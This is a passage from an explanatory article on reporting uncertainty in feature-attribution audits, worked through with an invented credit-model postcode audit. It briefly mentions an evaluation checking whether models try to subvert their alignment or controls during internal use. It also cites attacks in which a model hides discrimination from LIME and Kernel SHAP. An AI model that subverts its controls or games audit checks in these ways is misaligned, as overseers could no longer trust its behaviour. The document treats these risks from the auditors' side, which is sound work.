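Hwang and colleagues present the four-of-five rule as an illustration, not a validated safety threshold. It would be a weak threshold, because a feature that reaches the top three in only half of all possible runs has a 19% chance of passing. If a feature reaches the top three in all five runs, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would do so in more than 55% of all possible runs. With 20 out of 20, that lower bound rises to 86%.

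A completed checklist defines the quantity that the scores estimate, and repeated runs show how much a reader can rely on the resulting list. Neither proposal requires auditors to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, which they must do to support a claim of no effect. Hwang and colleagues also recommend reporting variation from retraining, but an audit of one deployed model should report that variation separately.

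### A combined reporting standard

The following list is a synthesis, not an adopted standard. It combines the two proposals with the intervals and tests described earlier.

| Item | What the auditor states |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Model version, output, audited people or prompts, features, baseline population, and rule for absent features |
| Sampling design | Every random step, and any draws that share a record, path or prompt |
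| Draws | The number of independent draws and the number of model evaluations |
| Reruns | The number of runs, and which random steps received new seeds |
| Intervals | Standard error, how the auditor computed it, confidence level, and any correction for testing many features |
| Rank stability | How often each feature or component enters the top-k set, and whether a test confirms the set |
| Tolerance | The largest effect that would be too small to matter, and the date the auditor chose it |
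| Sensitivity to baseline | The same scores for at least one other reasonable comparison |
| Raw draws | Where they are, who can check them, and the software version that produced them |

The number of draws can be misleading without the sampling design, because ten path points from each of ten baselines are not 100 independent draws. Reruns can also be misleading if the program uses the same background sample every time.

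The auditor should base the tolerance on the decision at stake. Suppose 2% of applicants are approved with a predicted risk less than one percentage point below the refusal threshold. An effect that raises everyone's predicted risk by at most one point could change at most 2% of applicants' outcomes from approval to refusal. A regulator might accept that for some features and find it far too high for others. The auditor should record the chosen tolerance somewhere that neither they nor the lender can alter later.

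Raw draws usually take little space to store, about 1.3 megabytes for 10,000 draws with 16 features. With the draws, a second auditor can recompute the standard errors and check whether a few extreme records account for most of a score. The background records may be personal data, so the auditor can publish summary figures and give the records only to a regulator or another trusted reviewer. Under Transluce's agreement, the full, unredacted findings similarly go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

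### Matching claims to evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. This approach also suits attribution audits, because the same attribution score can be strong evidence for one claim and almost irrelevant to another.

Sarpong and Commey warn against three claims they have found in published papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that a feature with a higher score matters more in the real world. Standard attribution methods support none of these claims without strong extra assumptions. In the linear credit model, for example, income had a score of −2 points for the applicant who earned 40,000, but another 1,000 of income would lower the predicted risk by only 0.4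 points.

| Claim | What attribution scores need to show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Income raised this applicant's predicted risk, compared with approved applicants" | An interval entirely above zero for that comparison | None for this narrow claim |
| "A higher income would have changed the decision" | Scores can only suggest what to test | Change the income and run the model again |
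| "These were the three main reasons" | Every feature in the set ranks above every feature outside it, allowing for error | A reason for choosing that baseline |
| "The model ignores postcode" | A score of zero is not enough | Inspection of the model, or tests that change only the postcode |
| "Postcode has a negligible average effect" | The whole interval lies within the tolerance | Tests in subgroups, where opposite effects could cancel in the average |
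| "The new version relies less on postcode" | An interval for the change, using the same draws for both versions | Direct tests on the same applicants |
| "Models trained this way don't rely on postcode" | Scores within the tolerance across retrained models | Direct tests on several of those models |
| "This circuit produces the behaviour" | Similar edges across fresh prompt sets, with the circuit's size fixed beforehand | Interventions on new prompts, and a comparison with random circuits |

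The strongest claims in the table need evidence from outside the attribution method. For example, one question in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them during internal use. A low score on an internal component wouldn't settle that. If reviewers checked 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, would have recognised any attempt, and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of sessions contain one. The unchecked sessions could still include a rare but serious attempt.

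### An invented postcode audit

Suppose a lender states that its credit model doesn't rely on postcode. An auditor tests this for applicants from ten postcode areas named before the model is run. Averaging the signed attribution scores over all applicants would be a poor test, because positive and negative scores can cancel. In a linear model, every feature's average score is zero when the audited applicants are also the background population.

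For each draw, the auditor picks one applicant from the ten areas, one background record and one random ordering of the features. The auditor then records how much the predicted risk of default changes when postcode joins. The standard deviation of the draws is 0.10. The completed report looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average Shapley value of postcode, as a probability of default, for last year's applicants from the ten areas, relative to all of last year's applicants; absent features take background values regardless of the present features |
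| Sampling design | A new applicant, background record and ordering for every draw |
| Draws | 100 independent draws, using 200 model outputs |
| Reruns | The 100 draws came from ten runs of ten, with new seeds for every random step; the spread between runs suggests a standard error of 0.011 |
| Interval | Score 0.004, standard error 0.010 from the individual draws, 90% interval −0.012 to 0.020; covers sampling error only |
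| Rank stability | Not applicable, because the claim doesn't concern postcode's rank |
| Tolerance | 0.01 in either direction, filed with the regulator before the first run |
| Sensitivity to baseline | Relative to approved applicants: score 0.009, 90% interval −0.007 to 0.025 |
| Raw draws | The regulator holds all draws, record numbers and seeds; 40 of the 100 draws are non-zero |

The interval extends beyond the tolerance, so the auditor can't conclude that the average effect is negligible. It also includes zero, so the auditor can't conclude that postcode raises the average risk.

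The 40 non-zero raw draws prove that the model uses postcode on at least some inputs. If changing the postcode never changed the output, every draw would be exactly zero. The same argument wouldn't work for Kernel SHAP with sampled coalitions, where the regression can give a small non-zero score by chance to a feature the model doesn't use.

Some of the sampled inputs may be unrealistic, since they combine fields from two people. Sarpong and Commey also describe attacks in which a model discriminates on real records but not on the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP create. The auditor therefore runs a direct test on 300 randomly chosen applicants from the ten areas. The auditor replaces only each applicant's postcode with that of someone elsewhere who has a similar income, job and credit history. This changes the lending decision for nine of the 300, or 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly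 1% to 6%.

The auditor could write the following conclusion:

> The model uses postcode. Changing only the postcode altered the lending decision for 9 of the 300 applicants we tested. On average, postcode added 0.4 percentage points to the predicted risk of applicants from the ten areas, compared with all applicants (90% interval: −1.2 to 2.0). We set a tolerance of 1 point before the audit. We cannot conclude from these results that the average effect is within that tolerance or that postcode raises the average risk.

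"We found no significant effect of postcode" would be true of the average score but very misleading as a summary of the audit. The lender's original statement is false if it means that the model doesn't use postcode, and unproven if it means only that the average effect in these areas is negligible.

More draws could settle the second version. If the score stayed the same, about 750 draws would bring the upper end of the interval down to the tolerance. If the true average is 0.4 points, the auditor would need about 1,700 draws for an 80% chance of bringing the upper end within the tolerance. The auditor should fix the number in advance and analyse the new draws separately. Extra draws cannot support the first version, because the model has already changed its output in response to postcode.

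### Cost

Repeating an explanation can take a lot of computation. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, one run of Kernel SHAP for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs took about five days.

But an audit rarely needs to explain every borrower five times. At the same speed, explaining 300 randomly chosen borrowers five times each would take four hours. The postcode audit takes much less computation because it needs only one feature's average score. Its follow-up run of 1,700 draws requires 3,400 model outputs, which a fast random forest could produce in under a second.

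Computing time is more of a problem when every refused applicant must receive reasons, since each person needs their own reruns. It could also be a problem for large language models, especially in an assessment that lasts only six weeks. A sensible rule would require a standard error for every score that supports a conclusion. Where the method allows it, the auditor can compute this from the draws of a single run, with almost no extra computation. Full reruns could be limited to a random sample of cases and any cases in dispute.

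Reporting uncertainty also takes much less computation than removing it. The lender may need thousands of extra draws to separate two nearly equal reasons, but it can instead report that the calculation doesn't separate them.

### False confidence and misread intervals

A narrow interval can make a poor explanation look authoritative. For example, a reader who saw only one of the two narrow intervals for the earlier income score would not know that using another comparison group reverses the score's sign.

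Requiring intervals could also encourage a lender to make its results look precise by replacing its background records with k-means centres, which give consistent scores for a different quantity. Sarpong and Commey's TreeSHAP example shows that a completed checklist can leave out an important source of error even when nobody intends to mislead.

These are good reasons not to publish intervals alone, but they are weaker objections to the full list, in which the auditor chooses the estimand before seeing the scores and reports a second baseline beside the first. Leaving out the intervals would not make the choice of baseline safer, and readers would lose their only information about sampling error.

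Readers may misread even correct intervals, taking one that includes zero as proof of no effect or assuming that two features are tied whenever their intervals overlap. Suppose two scores are 0.30 and 0.27, each with an independent standard error of 0.01. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.25 to 0.29. But the gap of 0.03 is 2.1 times its own standard error, which is enough to separate two features that the auditor chose in advance. If the ranking matters, the auditor should report the result of the comparison so that readers don't have to infer it from the intervals.

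Hwang and colleagues leave for future work how to explain this variation to non-experts. An applicant probably doesn't need the intervals. Alice's lender could write: "Your savings, checking account, credit history and the amount you asked for may all have counted against you. Our calculation cannot reliably tell which mattered most." This is less satisfying than a ranked list, but it wouldn't lead her to focus on a problem that ranked first only because of the random seed.
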